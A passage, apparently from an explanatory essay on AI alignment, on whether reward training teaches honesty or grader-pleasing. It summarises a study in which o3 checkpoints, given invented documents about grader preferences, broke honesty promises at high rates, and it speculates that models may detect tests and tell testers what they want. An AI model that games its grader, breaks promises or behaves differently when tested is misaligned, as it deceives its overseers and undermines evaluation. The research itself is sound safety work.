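Even if developers reward exactly the right behaviour, the model may not learn the rule they have in mind. Researchers call the person or program that gives out the rewards the *grader*. A model rewarded for honesty could learn "do not deceive" or "do whatever the grader rewards". Both rules fit every example the grader judges correctly, and any mistake it makes favours the second rule, so more feedback from the same grader cannot rule that rule out.

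In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the two rules by changing what models believed about the grader. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training, and trained each copy further on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one version, the documents said the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

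Each model then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a programming task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| From late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

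The later copy evidently gave much more weight to what the grader wanted than to what OpenAI's leadership wanted, and its written reasoning often showed this explicitly. The researchers found a similar trend in choices with no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later copies followed the grader's preference more often. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

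The method depends on the documents having really changed what the models believed, which is hard to check for the reasons the DeepMind researchers give. But Højmark and colleagues also tested it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. The results for o3 therefore seem fairly convincing. However, they come from unreleased versions without safety training, and breaking a promise is not always deception.

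The later copy kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it could apparently tell which action was honest. It had not learned to choose that action when it expected the grader to reward something else. These results are therefore not evidence that it lacked the concept of honesty.

A model can learn to please its grader only if it has some idea that a grader exists. For a model without this idea, "do not deceive" might be the simplest rule that fits its rewards. But long training on graded tasks gives a model many chances to learn how its graders behave, which may be why the later copy of o3 responded to them so much more strongly. Having more concepts can therefore make the wrong rule, pleasing the grader, easier to learn as well as the right one.

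This also makes it harder to interpret successful training. The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded for traits such as honesty may have become more honest in general. But a model that had learned to give answers that graders reward could also do well on an unfamiliar deception test, if it detected that it was being tested and predicted which answers the testers wanted.
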